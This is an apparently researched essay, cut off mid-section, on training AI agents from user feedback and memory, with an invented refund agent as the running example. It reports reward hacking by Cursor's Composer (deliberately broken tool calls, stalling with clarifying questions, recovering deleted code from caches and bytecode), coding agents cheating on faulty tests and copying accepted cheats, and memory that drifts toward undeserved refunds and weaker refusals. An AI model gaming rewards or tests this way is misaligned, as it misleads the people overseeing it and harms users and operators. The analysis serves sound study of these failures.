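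The content of the extra message matters. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, gave the teacher either a reference solution or a critique that followed the student's reasoning step by step. Students trained with the critique scored 5.27 points higher than those trained with the solution and 16.11 points higher than those trained using GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward. The critique changed the probabilities mainly where the reasoning had failed.

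Such gains don't prove that the student learned from the extra information. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, trained models on mathematics with teachers that saw either the worked solution or only the problem. The teachers without the solution often did as well or better. The largest gains came when the teacher reasoned at length and the student answered directly, so the student seems to have benefited from the teacher's longer reasoning. Kara and Ersoy's three conditions did not include a teacher without feedback. A company that tries this method should include one, or it may credit its customers' replies with an improvement it could have had without them.

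A customer's reply may also contain facts that the agent had no way of knowing. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) shows that the best a student can do in this case is match the average of the teacher's predictions over everything the teacher might have seen. Trying to close the remaining gap teaches the student accidental associations. For example, if a customer admits after getting a refund that they dropped the kettle, the teacher will favour a refusal. The agent saw only a report of a broken kettle, so it might learn to refuse refunds to people who report broken kettles.

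This guidance is dense, which speeds up learning but can also narrow the range of a model's outputs. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation in mathematics, calls this narrowing "collapse" and treats it as the method's main failure. The review cites losses of up to 17% on models that reason before answering. Self-distillation needs far fewer generated tokens than GRPO, but in one comparison each update took 20.6 seconds, against 11.2 for GRPO.

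Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the hidden reward of the user who is replying. That suits someone who wants a formal email, but it creates a more basic difficulty for the refund agent. A customer who replies to a correct refusal with "I want my money back" is also telling the model what would please them, and the teacher will shift towards granting the refund. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method by itself can't distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to steer the model.

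### OpenClaw-RL

OpenClaw-RL uses both kinds of signal. The judge scores each action and decides whether the user's reply or the tool's result contains a useful correction. If it does, the judge writes a hint of one to three sentences, and the model acts as the teacher when given that hint in its prompt. Scores are available for most actions, while hints are rarer but more informative. The training loss adds the two signals with equal weight. The system keeps serving users while it judges and trains, and it updates the model after every 16 samples.

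A badly chosen hint can make the model's original tokens look very improbable and destabilise training. The judge therefore writes three candidate hints, and the program picks the one under which teacher and student agree best on the most likely tokens. The program also caps the influence of any single token. In a test with a larger model, training reached the goal in about 12.5 sessions on average when hints were chosen this way, against 16.1 with random hints. In a separate tool-use experiment, answers grew longer without the cap, and half of them hit the length limit, compared with a fifth with the cap.

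In the main test, a language model simulated a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher who used OpenClaw to do, grade and comment on school mathematics homework. The student wanted answers that didn't look machine-written, without bold text or numbered lists. The teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!" None of them stated their preference in the first message. Wang and colleagues counted the sessions until the agent's first response satisfied the user three times in a row, and averaged the counts over five trials.

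| Method | Sessions needed, one model shared by all three users | Sessions needed, a separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (stored memory, same weights) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (stored memory, same weights) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Scores and hints worked better together than either did alone. But when each user had a separate model, it learned no faster from changes to its weights than from notes stored in a memory. The shared model learned faster, which Wang and colleagues suggest may be because the three preferences were related. Real customers and the company serving them, however, may have incompatible preferences.

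The test also measured only style. It checked whether the grading comments were long enough and the teacher's remarks warm enough, not whether the grading was right. It is good evidence that an agent can pick up a user's tastes from a few conversations, but it provides very little evidence about whether the agent would make better decisions. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections could poison a model that learns from them directly.

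### LOFA

Real customers use the shopping agent Jingyan on the Chinese retail site JD.com. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) used its logs to build LOFA, which learns first from purchases and then from customers' corrections. They trained the model Qwen3-8B.

In the first stage, the model reads a logged conversation and ranks the available products. A reply in the wrong format gets a reward of −1. Otherwise, the reward depends on where the model ranked the product the customer bought: 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third, and 0 for anything below tenth. Because the log already contains the purchase, the program can score any number of new rankings against it. This avoids the problem of having only one attempt per request, and Zhang and colleagues ran GRPO with groups of five.

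In the second stage, another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, checks the customer's next message for a correction. The customer may have criticised the reply, added a requirement that the agent could have guessed, rejected everything, or compared two products. If the customer changed the subject, the program drops the example. DeepSeek also writes a short explanation of what went wrong. The teacher is the shopping model with the customer's message and DeepSeek's analysis added to its prompt. On-policy distillation trains the version that sees only the original conversation to imitate this teacher.

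The logs supplied 7,001 conversations that ended in a purchase and 8,249 examples of feedback. Zhang and colleagues held back 698 of the conversations and 812 of the feedback examples for testing. To test the second stage, they had DeepSeek judge whether a new reply resolved the customer's complaint.

| Training | Bought product ranked first | Bought product in top ten | Complaints resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
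| None | 26.8% | 61.0% | 54.7% |
| Purchases only | 41.1% | 85.7% | 56.8% |
| Corrections only | 27.8% | 59.6% | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then corrections | 42.1% | 89.1% | 60.2% |

Training on purchases improved the model's product rankings and training on corrections improved its answers to complaints, but each had little effect on the other task. Training on both gave the best result on each measure, though on complaints it beat corrections alone by about one test case out of 812.

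No customer saw the new agent's replies. A purchase in the logs depends partly on what the old agent recommended, so a model that ranks the purchased product first has predicted what people did under the old agent. Finding out whether customers would buy more from the new agent, or be happier with what they bought, requires a live test.

Another weakness of the complaint scores is that the same model, DeepSeek, identified the complaints and judged whether the new replies resolved them. In one published case, a customer wanted an outfit that could arrive that day. The old agent offered sets from the brands NASA MARVEL and Playboy, both marked for next-day delivery, and the customer neither replied nor bought anything. The program treated this silence as a rejection. The trained model again suggested sets from those two brands, now with a note about 30-minute express delivery, and DeepSeek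 counted the problem as resolved. The example doesn't show that either set could have arrived that day.

### Hints at the faulty step in Composer 2.5

Credit assignment is especially hard for coding agents because a trajectory can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes an agent that calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error, and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The one mistake barely affects the final reward. During training, Cursor inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a reminder of which tools are available. The model without the hint then learns from the model with it for that turn only, while the usual reward still covers the whole trajectory.

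This is distillation applied to a step that someone has already identified as faulty, so it doesn't provide a way to find that step. It works for a missing tool because the error message identifies the faulty step. A refund agent that misread a delivery record would get no error message, so an auditor would have to find the mistake.

Cursor gives no figures for the effect of the hints alone. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a news summary, reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents. But Cursor also trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous version, so the ranking can't show how much the hints helped.

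### Mixing approval with audits

The refund company would like to keep the plentiful signal from its customers and correct it with audits. It could set the reward to predicted approval plus a bonus *b* whenever an auditor finds the decision correct. Meta had a similar choice to make when it weighted predicted Love reactions against other rewards. With the invented approval rates, and every decision audited, the rewards are:

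| Request | Grant | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Deserves a refund | 0.9 + *b* | 0.2 |
| Does not deserve one | 0.9 | 0.2 + *b* |

When a customer deserves a refund, granting it always earns a higher reward than refusing. When a customer doesn't, refusing earns more only if 0.2 + *b* is greater than 0.9, so *b* must be above 0.7. With a bonus of 0.5, the company would still be training its agent to grant undeserved refunds, even though it audited every decision.

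Auditing every case is too expensive. If the company audits a random 5% of cases and gives no bonus for the rest, a correct refusal earns 0.2 + 0.05*b* on average, so the bonus *b* must be above 14.

A bonus that large makes training noisy. At *b* = 15, a correct refusal earns 0.2 in 19 of 20 cases and 15.2 in the other. The average is 0.95, only 0.05 more than an undeserved grant earns, while the standard deviation is about 3.3. The company would need about 17,000 correct refusals before that advantage reached twice its standard error, and only 4,000 undeserving requests arrive each week. At *b* = 28, about 300 refusals would be enough, but the rare audits would dominate the reward, and each mistake by an auditor would change it by 28 points. Live feedback is noisy even without such a bonus. Cursor reports that its training on users' reactions needs large batches to make progress, even though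 the data is on-policy.

With GRPO, no bonus is large enough. Suppose the agent attempts an undeserving request four times, granting it once and refusing it three times. Without an audit, the rewards are 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the grant gets an advantage of +1.73. With an audit that covers all four attempts, the grant gets −1.73, whether *b* is 1 or 1,000, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus. The 95% of groups that aren't audited push the agent towards the undeserved grant, and the 5% that are audited push it away equally strongly. Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch would restore the threshold of 14.

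The company could instead take approval out of the reward for decisions and train the agent's decisions only on audited cases. Any positive bonus would then favour the correct decision, but the agent would learn from only 500 of its 10,000 weekly requests. Alternatively, the company could fit a reward model to past audits and use it to score every request. If that model scored correct refusals 0.6 higher on average than undeserved grants, a bonus weight of about 1.2 would be enough to outweigh approval. The agent would get a signal on every decision, but 95% of those signals would be predictions of what an auditor would have found, so the agent would also learn from the model's errors.

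## Changing the model, its instructions or its memory

A company needs a reward only if it wants to retrain the model. Suppose an auditor finds that the refund agent turned down the customer with the broken kettle because the courier had marked the parcel as delivered. The lesson is that a delivery scan doesn't prove a parcel arrived intact. The company could train this into the model's weights, add it to the agent's instructions, or put it in a memory, which is a store of notes that the agent searches while it works. A system could draft any of these changes for a person to approve before it takes effect.

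| | Weights | Instructions | Memory | Change approved by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | From a hundred conversations to many thousands | One clear lesson | One correction or one finished task | One complaint, and a reviewer who knows the right answer |
| Speed | Hours or days | The next request | The next request that resembles the old one | Depends on the reviewer |
| Reach | Possibly every decision, including unrelated ones | Every request | Requests for which the search finds the note | As wide as the reviewer makes it |
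| Readability | Nobody can read the lesson | Anyone can read it | Each note is readable, but a large store is hard to survey | Readable, with a record of who approved it and why |
| Reversal | Restore the old weights and lose the rest of the update | Delete the line | Delete the note and any later notes based on it | Withdraw the rule from wherever it went |
| Typical failure | Changes in behaviour that nobody intended | A rule for special cases applied to all | A wrong or badly worded note that the agent keeps reusing | A backlog, or approval out of habit |

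For the refund agent, the most important difference between these methods is how many requests a change affects. An instruction applies to every request as soon as the company saves it, and so does any mistake in it. A note in memory affects a request only if the agent's search finds it. Retraining might improve how the agent handles cases that the feedback didn't mention, such as a claim for a torn coat, but it might also change behaviour that the company wanted to keep. The company can't find such changes by reading the model's weights, so it has to test the agent.

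### Which routes companies use

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed agents and surveyed practitioners about 86 deployed systems. Fourteen of the 20 teams used models as supplied. Five teams fine-tuned theirs on examples, though three of those teams did so only for some clients. One team, working on scientific discovery, used a model trained with reinforcement learning. Teams said that tuning takes a lot of work and that they have to repeat it when the underlying model changes.

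Instructions can also fail when the model changes. Some teams kept an old model running beside its replacement because their prompts and workflows depended on the old one's behaviour. In the survey, people wrote the prompts entirely by hand in 34% of systems and drafted them with a language model's help in 45%. Only 9% used an optimiser, a program that searches for wording that scores better.

Pan and colleagues' main findings don't cover memory. They recruited many participants through their own professional networks in 2025, and they don't present their figures as estimates of how common each method is. Even so, Cursor, which retrains its agent on live feedback about every five hours, looks like an exception.

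### Learning without new weights

The banking test by Tablan and colleagues, in which a program checks the final state of a database, compared two kinds of feedback. The agent could search about 700 policy documents, and it attempted each of 97 tasks four times with a simulated customer. In one version of the test, it learned after each attempt only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. It then wrote a rule about what to do in that situation, which it could look up in later attempts. The results for Mistral Large, a model with openly available weights, were:

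| Feedback | Attempts that succeeded | Tasks solved at least once | Successes repeated on the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no memory | 6.4% | 13 of 97 | – |
| Right or wrong | 10.3% | 16 of 97 | 88% |
| Right answer after a failure | 17.0% | 32 of 97 | 65% |

When the agent learned only that an attempt was wrong, Tablan and colleagues let it record only what to avoid, because the verdict ruled out just one course of action. With verdicts alone, the agent solved five of the 84 tasks that it never solved without memory, compared with 22 when it received the right answers. It repeated its successes less reliably with the right answers, perhaps because those successes included tasks that it could not have worked out by itself. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, improved from 24.8% to 39.7% with the right answers, but Tablan and colleagues did not test it with verdicts alone.

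The conditions favoured memory, since the feedback was never wrong and the same tasks were repeated. The researchers were also testing their own company's product, and they ran each condition only once. They argue that the agent wasn't just storing answers, because the conversations varied and each model also benefited from the other's notes, but both models worked on the same 97 tasks. On first attempts, the agent did about as well as it did without memory, even though by late in that round its store already held lessons from most of the other tasks. Lessons seem to have helped with the task they came from and hardly at all with others, which Tablan and colleagues attribute to the tasks having little in common. A refund agent would benefit to the extent that its requests repeat.

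*Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF)*, from the data-software company Databricks, describes a test the company ran with new questions. An assistant answered questions about Databricks' documentation and received short comments based on a list of experts' expectations. One example comment is that an answer about dates should work in PostgreSQL, a database system. The assistant stores each comment, retrieves it for related questions, and uses it to search the documents and write the answer.

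Databricks claims that 32 comments raised the assistant's score for meeting the experts' expectations from 11.7% to nearly 80%. The comments and the grading used the same expectations, so this mainly shows that the assistant followed the comments on new questions. The score for completeness, based on separate reference answers, rose by 12 percentage points, which is better evidence of improvement. However, LLM judges gave both scores, and the assistant only answered questions.

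A system can build a handbook instead of storing comments as they come. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-step method for doing this, called ACE.

1. The agent attempts a task and marks which existing entries helped or misled it.
2. A second call to the language model looks through the attempt for lessons.
3. A third call turns the lessons into short entries.
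4. Ordinary code adds them to the handbook, updates a count of how often each entry helped or harmed, and removes duplicates.

ACE never has the language model rewrite the whole handbook. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested it on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps such as email. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4% without a handbook, and ACE added up to 17.1 points using only the results of running the agent's code. On average, ACE outperformed other strong methods by 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial tasks.

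A later comparison was less favourable to ACE. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, ran it on AppWorld with other models. Qwen3.5-27B completed 76% of tasks when ACE had the correct solutions to learn from, 65% when it didn't, and 66% with no memory. The model completed 73% when given logs of earlier attempts with no lessons drawn from them. GPT-5-Mini completed 10% with ACE, even with correct solutions, compared with 14% with no memory and 23% with the logs.

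ACE's results therefore depend on the model and, at least for Qwen, on whether someone supplies the right answers. A refund agent would also need those answers, because its payment tool raises no error when a refund is undeserved.

### Putting experience into the weights

Notes also take up room in the prompt, and a model can use only a limited number of them. In the text-game experiments by Dong and colleagues, the model's success rate rose as it collected lessons and then levelled off. At this point their method, Online Experiential Learning, moves the lessons into the weights by on-policy distillation, which trains the model to match a frozen copy of itself that has the lessons in its prompt.

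After training, the student did better than the model had done with the lessons in its prompt. Each round of training used 1,280 or 6,400 recorded games, and the researchers tested the results on 128 new game maps. The models were small, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In one series, the model's answers shrank to about 70% of their original length by the third round, so it needed less computation for each move.

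In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) used only 100 scenarios. Their agent, built on Qwen3-8B, had to follow several complicated rules while another model, playing the user, tried to talk it into breaking them. This is closer to a refund agent's work than a puzzle game is. A program checked whether the agent had kept the rules and supplied the reward. The system stored recent conversations and repeatedly trained the agent on them while it continued to serve users. Training changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original model.

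| Method | Rules kept, all scenarios | Rules kept, scenarios still to come |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 27.2% | – |
| Earlier examples in the prompt | 24.1% | 28.3% |
| REINFORCE++ (training on rewards) | 43.9% | 37.0% |
| PPO (training on rewards) | 49.0% | 37.6% |
| Self-distillation | 75.2% | 61.2% |

The last column is the fairer test because the figures for all scenarios include ones the agent had trained on. Self-distillation still does best there by a wide margin. It also caused less forgetting, with performance on earlier scenarios falling 4.2 points from its best level, compared with 8.9 points for examples in the prompt.

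Adding old examples to a prompt is a crude kind of memory, though, so the experiment doesn't show that retraining would beat a well-kept handbook. The reward also came from a checker with access to the rules, and a company relying on customers' ratings wouldn't have such a checker.

Reusing conversations made better use of a small dataset. With REINFORCE++, performance improved when the system kept each conversation for up to 25 updates, but collapsed when it kept them for 50, because the agent had changed too much for the older conversations to reflect its current behaviour. With self-distillation, performance did not collapse at 50 updates.

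### From a complaint to an approved rule

A person can stop a bad lesson before it reaches the agent. Snowflake's *Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory* demonstrates this with an agent that answers questions about a retailer's sales. Snowflake sells the software, and the test is synthetic.

1. A user asks how many orders there were in 2025, and the agent answers 11,450. The user clicks thumbs-down and comments that the count looks too high.
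2. The system uses the request's ID to find the trajectory, including the database query and its results. A language model reads it together with the complaint and drafts a case file. The draft raises the possibility that the agent counted test orders, and asks whether it should leave them out.
3. The person responsible for the data confirms that orders in the "INTERNAL" channel are tests and approves a rule to exclude them from all metrics. The correct count is 10,891, so the agent had included 559 test orders.
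4. The system stores the rule as a separate entry that the agent can search for.
5. Another user asks about January to June 2026. The agent retrieves the rule and answers 5,451, where without it the answer would have been 5,734.

The complaint didn't contain the rule, so any rule the language model produced would have been a guess. The reviewer supplied the missing fact and decided that it should apply to every metric, not just a single order count. A rule that broad can cause new errors. For example, if someone later asked for the number of test orders, the agent might exclude them all and answer zero.

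Snowflake deliberately built an agent without three rules. With those rules approved and added, the agent answered all 33 new questions correctly, while an identical agent without them got 48% right. This shows that an agent can apply a missing fact once somebody supplies it, but real errors often have other causes.

A refund company would have a harder time, because its complaints are a poor guide to its mistakes. In the invented example, if every customer gave a rating, the current agent would receive 4,010 thumbs-downs a week:

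| Decision | Number a week | Thumbs-downs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refusal | 3,400 | 2,720 |
| Correct grant | 5,100 | 510 |
| Wrong refusal | 900 | 720 |
| Wrong grant | 600 | 60 |

About four in five complaints would concern correct decisions, and the reviewer would have to reject them. Among the real mistakes, the reviewer would see 12 wrong refusals for every wrong grant. Even a reviewer who never made an error would therefore approve rules that mostly made the agent more lenient.

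If only 2% of customers gave ratings, one person could read the roughly 80 complaints a week, but only about one of them would concern an undeserved refund. So the company would have to add a random sample of granted refunds to the reviewer's queue.

### How stored lessons go wrong

Without a reviewer, one badly judged refund can be enough to change an agent's later decisions. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that remembered its past actions and the ratings they received. Every ten rounds, they tested it on ten requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its rate of unsafe decisions jumped. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings, although nobody had changed its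 weights.

This was a small simulation, so the exact timing means little. Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which a questionable action had earned good feedback. With that history in memory, leading models acted at the expense of the user or the operator in more than 60% of cases, but they never did so without it. The researchers designed the cases to mislead, so the rate in real use could be much lower. Telling the models that their memories were only for reference reduced the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

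Memory can also weaken an agent's safety even when no single entry looks harmful. A coding agent in the same research collected general strategies from ordinary programming tasks. With these in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of harmful requests, compared with 99.4% before. Models that stored lessons in their weights, by training on tasks they had generated themselves, also became less safe. Their decline was gradual, and further safety training reversed only part of it.

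A correct lesson can do harm without its conditions. "A delivery scan does not disprove a damage claim" might turn into "do not rely on delivery scans", and the agent would then refund people who falsely claim that their parcel never came. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that language models drop such conditions when they summarise experience. The models also grouped unrelated tasks together, and wrote rules that were too narrow when all their examples were alike.

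Retrieving a lesson only for related requests limits the damage, but the system has to determine which requests are related. Databricks calls this the problem of scoping. The PostgreSQL comment should apply to every later question about that kind of database code, but not to a question about which charting software to use.

Repeatedly rewriting an agent's notes removes details even when every lesson starts out correct. In one case reported by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, a language model rewrote all of an agent's notes after each step. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. One step later, the model had cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes. ACE's separate entries are meant to prevent such a collapse.

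Zhang, Lin and colleagues separated the effect of rewriting notes from the effect of bad evidence. They took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could already solve without memory and gave it the correct solutions to summarise. When it summarised them all at once, it still solved every puzzle. When it updated its notes after each puzzle, it solved only about 53% by the tenth round. The evidence was the same in both cases, so the repeated updates must have caused the decline.

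The decline can take a while to appear. In a longer test on similar puzzles, coding agents managed their own notes and could revise or delete them:

| Model | No memory | Best result with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Only Claude Sonnet 5 ended ahead of its starting point, but a company that tested any of these agents when it was performing best would have concluded that memory helped.

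Zhang, Lin and colleagues recommend keeping the original records and summarising only when there is a good reason. Agents that could choose usually kept the records and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to summarise every time. But Dong and colleagues found that extracted lessons worked much better than raw records. This may be partly because their system adds new lessons to the end of the list and never rewrites the old ones. Their models were also smaller and may have had more trouble using long logs.

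Keeping the records also makes it easier to trace an error, but deleting a bad note may not remove the error. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how an incorrect lesson affects the agent's next trajectories, and the agent then derives the same lesson from them. The paper's alternative is to store trajectories and their outcomes, and write new guidance for each task. This produced higher overall success on new tasks than the other memory designs tested, although an old mistake can still influence the agent through the stored trajectories.

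Agents may also treat old records as permission. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. Vaid instructed them not to write code specially to satisfy a test, and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. In the main experiments, which used gpt-5.6-luna, 7% of agents working alone cheated. When agents could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

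The cheat showed the agents how to pass the test, and its acceptance suggested that cheating was allowed. Marking the cheat as a mistake only partly undid this effect. In one experiment, agents copied an accepted cheat 96% of the time, and 68% of the time when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats cheated anyway.

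The effect of seeing an accepted cheat varied a lot between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. The effect also weakened when agents received less of the earlier record. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record was empty. When a new agent received only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

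All of these experiments used programming tasks with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. But a refund agent that looks up similar past cases could be misled in the same way by an undeserved refund the company once let through. If an audit later reverses that decision, adding a warning to the record may not be enough. Removing the case from the agent's memory seems safer, although Vaid leaves open whether removal stops the copying.

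## What happened in four live systems

Most of the experiments described so far used simulated users, benchmarks or old logs. Cursor, Meta, OpenAI and Airbnb each changed a live system in response to feedback, gave the new version to real users and published some of the results. Only Cursor's Composer is fully an agent. Meta AI and ChatGPT are chatbots in these accounts, and Airbnb's system drafted replies for human support staff. JD.com's LOFA is more recent, but Zhang and colleagues tested it only on logged conversations.

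### Cursor's Composer

Composer reads and edits files and runs terminal commands for programmers. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues explain that a simulation can reproduce the programmer's computer fairly well, but not the programmer. Training on live use avoids that problem, and Cursor does it in a repeating cycle:

1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version, and a data pipeline turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
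2. The training program adjusts the model's weights.
3. Cursor runs the new version through its own tests, including a benchmark called CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts collecting responses to it.

The cycle takes about five hours, so users may work with several versions of Composer in one day. Jackson and colleagues don't give a formula for the reward, but part of it depends on the edits Composer makes.

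Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. Edits by the new version stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the length of the test, the starting levels or any error range. Given how heavily Cursor is used, the differences may well be real, but nobody outside the company can check without those figures.

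A bigger problem is that two of the three measures closely resemble the reward. Cursor trained Composer on users' reactions to its work and then used such reactions to measure its improvement. An improvement therefore shows that training produced better reactions, as intended, but not that the code was better. In the SWE-chat study, for example, developers kept a larger share of the code in the sessions that introduced more security vulnerabilities.

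### Two ways Composer avoided bad rewards

Composer sometimes calls a tool incorrectly, for example by leaving out a required value. Cursor at first discarded examples with broken calls from the training data, so they could never bring a negative reward. As a result, Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Some simple arithmetic explains why this paid. Cursor hasn't published its reward values, so suppose that success earns +1, failure earns −1 and a discarded call counts as 0. If the chance of success is *p*, a genuine attempt earns on average

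*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

The average reward for an attempt is negative whenever *p*, the chance of success, is below one half. On a task with a 30% chance of success, an attempt earns −0.4 on average and a broken call earns 0, so the agent gets more reward by breaking the call.

Training can make an action more likely even if that action never earns a positive reward, because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one. When training makes a failing attempt less likely, other actions become more likely. Here those included the broken calls, and nothing in the data lowered their probability again.

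Cursor fixed the fault by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, a genuine attempt is better whenever its chance of success, *p*, is above zero, because its expected reward is 2*p* − 1.

Cursor had deliberately used the same arithmetic in an earlier product, Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the user accepts the suggestion, −0.25 if they reject it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is *p* − 0.25, so Tab should show one only when *p* is above 25%. Showing nothing can be useful because a wrong suggestion interrupts the programmer. Cursor's original rule gave broken tool calls the same protection from a negative reward, even though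 they are useless.

Tab's training cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) but saw fewer unwanted ones.

A high acceptance rate can also be misleading. GitHub at first tuned Copilot, a rival to Tab, for the highest acceptance rate possible. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company later realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, so it began to count the characters that users accepted and kept. Tab's full reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion.

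If the refund agent could hand cases over to a human and the company left those cases out of training, handing over a case would earn zero reward. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the agent would learn to hand over every case it was more likely to get wrong than right. That threshold of one half might be sensible, but the company would have set it by accident. If staff time were cheap and wrong refunds expensive, the company might want the agent to hand over far more cases.

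Composer's second hack was harder to recognise because asking a clarifying question is often the right response to an ambiguous request. Composer received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it began to ask questions to put off risky edits. A sound reward function would at some point score another question lower than an attempt, but Cursor's never did. Jackson and colleagues say that the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if nobody had stepped in. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate, though it hasn't published the new formula.

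This hack would also have raised one of Cursor's published measures, the share of edits that persist. In an invented set of 100 requests, 80 are easy and 20 are risky, and users keep 90% of the edits on easy requests and 40% of those on risky ones. An agent that edits in every case makes 100 edits, and users keep 72 + 8 = 80. An agent that answers the risky requests with questions instead of edits makes 80 edits, and users keep 72. The share that persists is 90% for the second agent and 80% for the first, although the second agent's users receive less working code. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether Cursor ran its A/B test before or after it fixed this fault, or how many edits each version made.

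### Whether real users expose hacks

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because the model can exploit any weakness in the way the company collects data and turns it into rewards. But they also argue that hacking is harder to get away with in live training. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each attempted hack helps the company find a flaw in its system.

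Cursor's own examples give this argument only limited support. The company discovered the clarifying questions by monitoring the editing rate, a measure separate from the reward. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how it found the broken calls. Users may have complained about them, but the complaints could hardly have corrected the training, because the pipeline was discarding the examples they were about.

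Cheating can also be detected in simulated training. For some of Composer 2.5's training tasks, Cursor had an agent delete a feature from a codebase, and Composer then had to reimplement it and pass the original tests. In one task, Composer worked out the format of a leftover type-checking cache to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor found both workarounds with monitoring tools that use agents to inspect the model's behaviour. In both live and simulated training, Cursor caught hacks by examining the model's behaviour as well as its scores.

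Jackson and colleagues also say that if the reward captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition. This is correct, but both hacks arose because the reward didn't capture what users wanted.

Users can expose a hack only if it hurts them and they notice. The argument is therefore strongest for software, where a bad edit soon causes trouble for the person who asked for it. It is much weaker for refunds, because customers have no reason to report an undeserved one.

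### Meta AI

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on Love reactions, which users leave by pressing and holding a reply and choosing a heart. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one. Users tended to leave them in conversations about personal writing, recommendations or companionship, often as a friendly way to end the chat.

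Meta chose Love reactions, although they were rare, because they were easy to interpret, numerous enough at Meta's scale and correlated with retention. People who used them were more likely to be active between 8 and 14 days after their first day, even after Han and colleagues adjusted for how much they used the chatbot that day. The correlation was stronger than for thumbs-ups. The replies people loved did not necessarily bring them back, because someone who already enjoys the chatbot is likely both to use Love reactions and to return.

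The team built a reward model from Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model, and trained it on a million examples from real conversations. They raised the share of loved replies in this dataset to 10%, since at the natural rate it would have contained only about a thousand. They counted every reply without a heart as a negative example, including those that satisfied users who never leave hearts. On new conversations, the model's area under the ROC curve was 0.85, meaning it would score a randomly chosen loved reply above a randomly chosen unloved one 85% of the time.

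Han and colleagues knew before they used the reward model that it had two faults. It was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so they thought it suitable only for improving tone and style. It also sometimes gave low scores to replies that rightly refused a request. Filtering the training data barely helped, and they relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

Meta then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot. All three weighted the reward for helpfulness at 0.7 and the reward for safety at 0.3, both based on trained annotators' judgements. They differed in the weight on predicted Love reactions, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four replies, the relevant reward model picked the best, and the chatbot learned from that one. A KL penalty limited how far it moved from its starting point.

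Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each:

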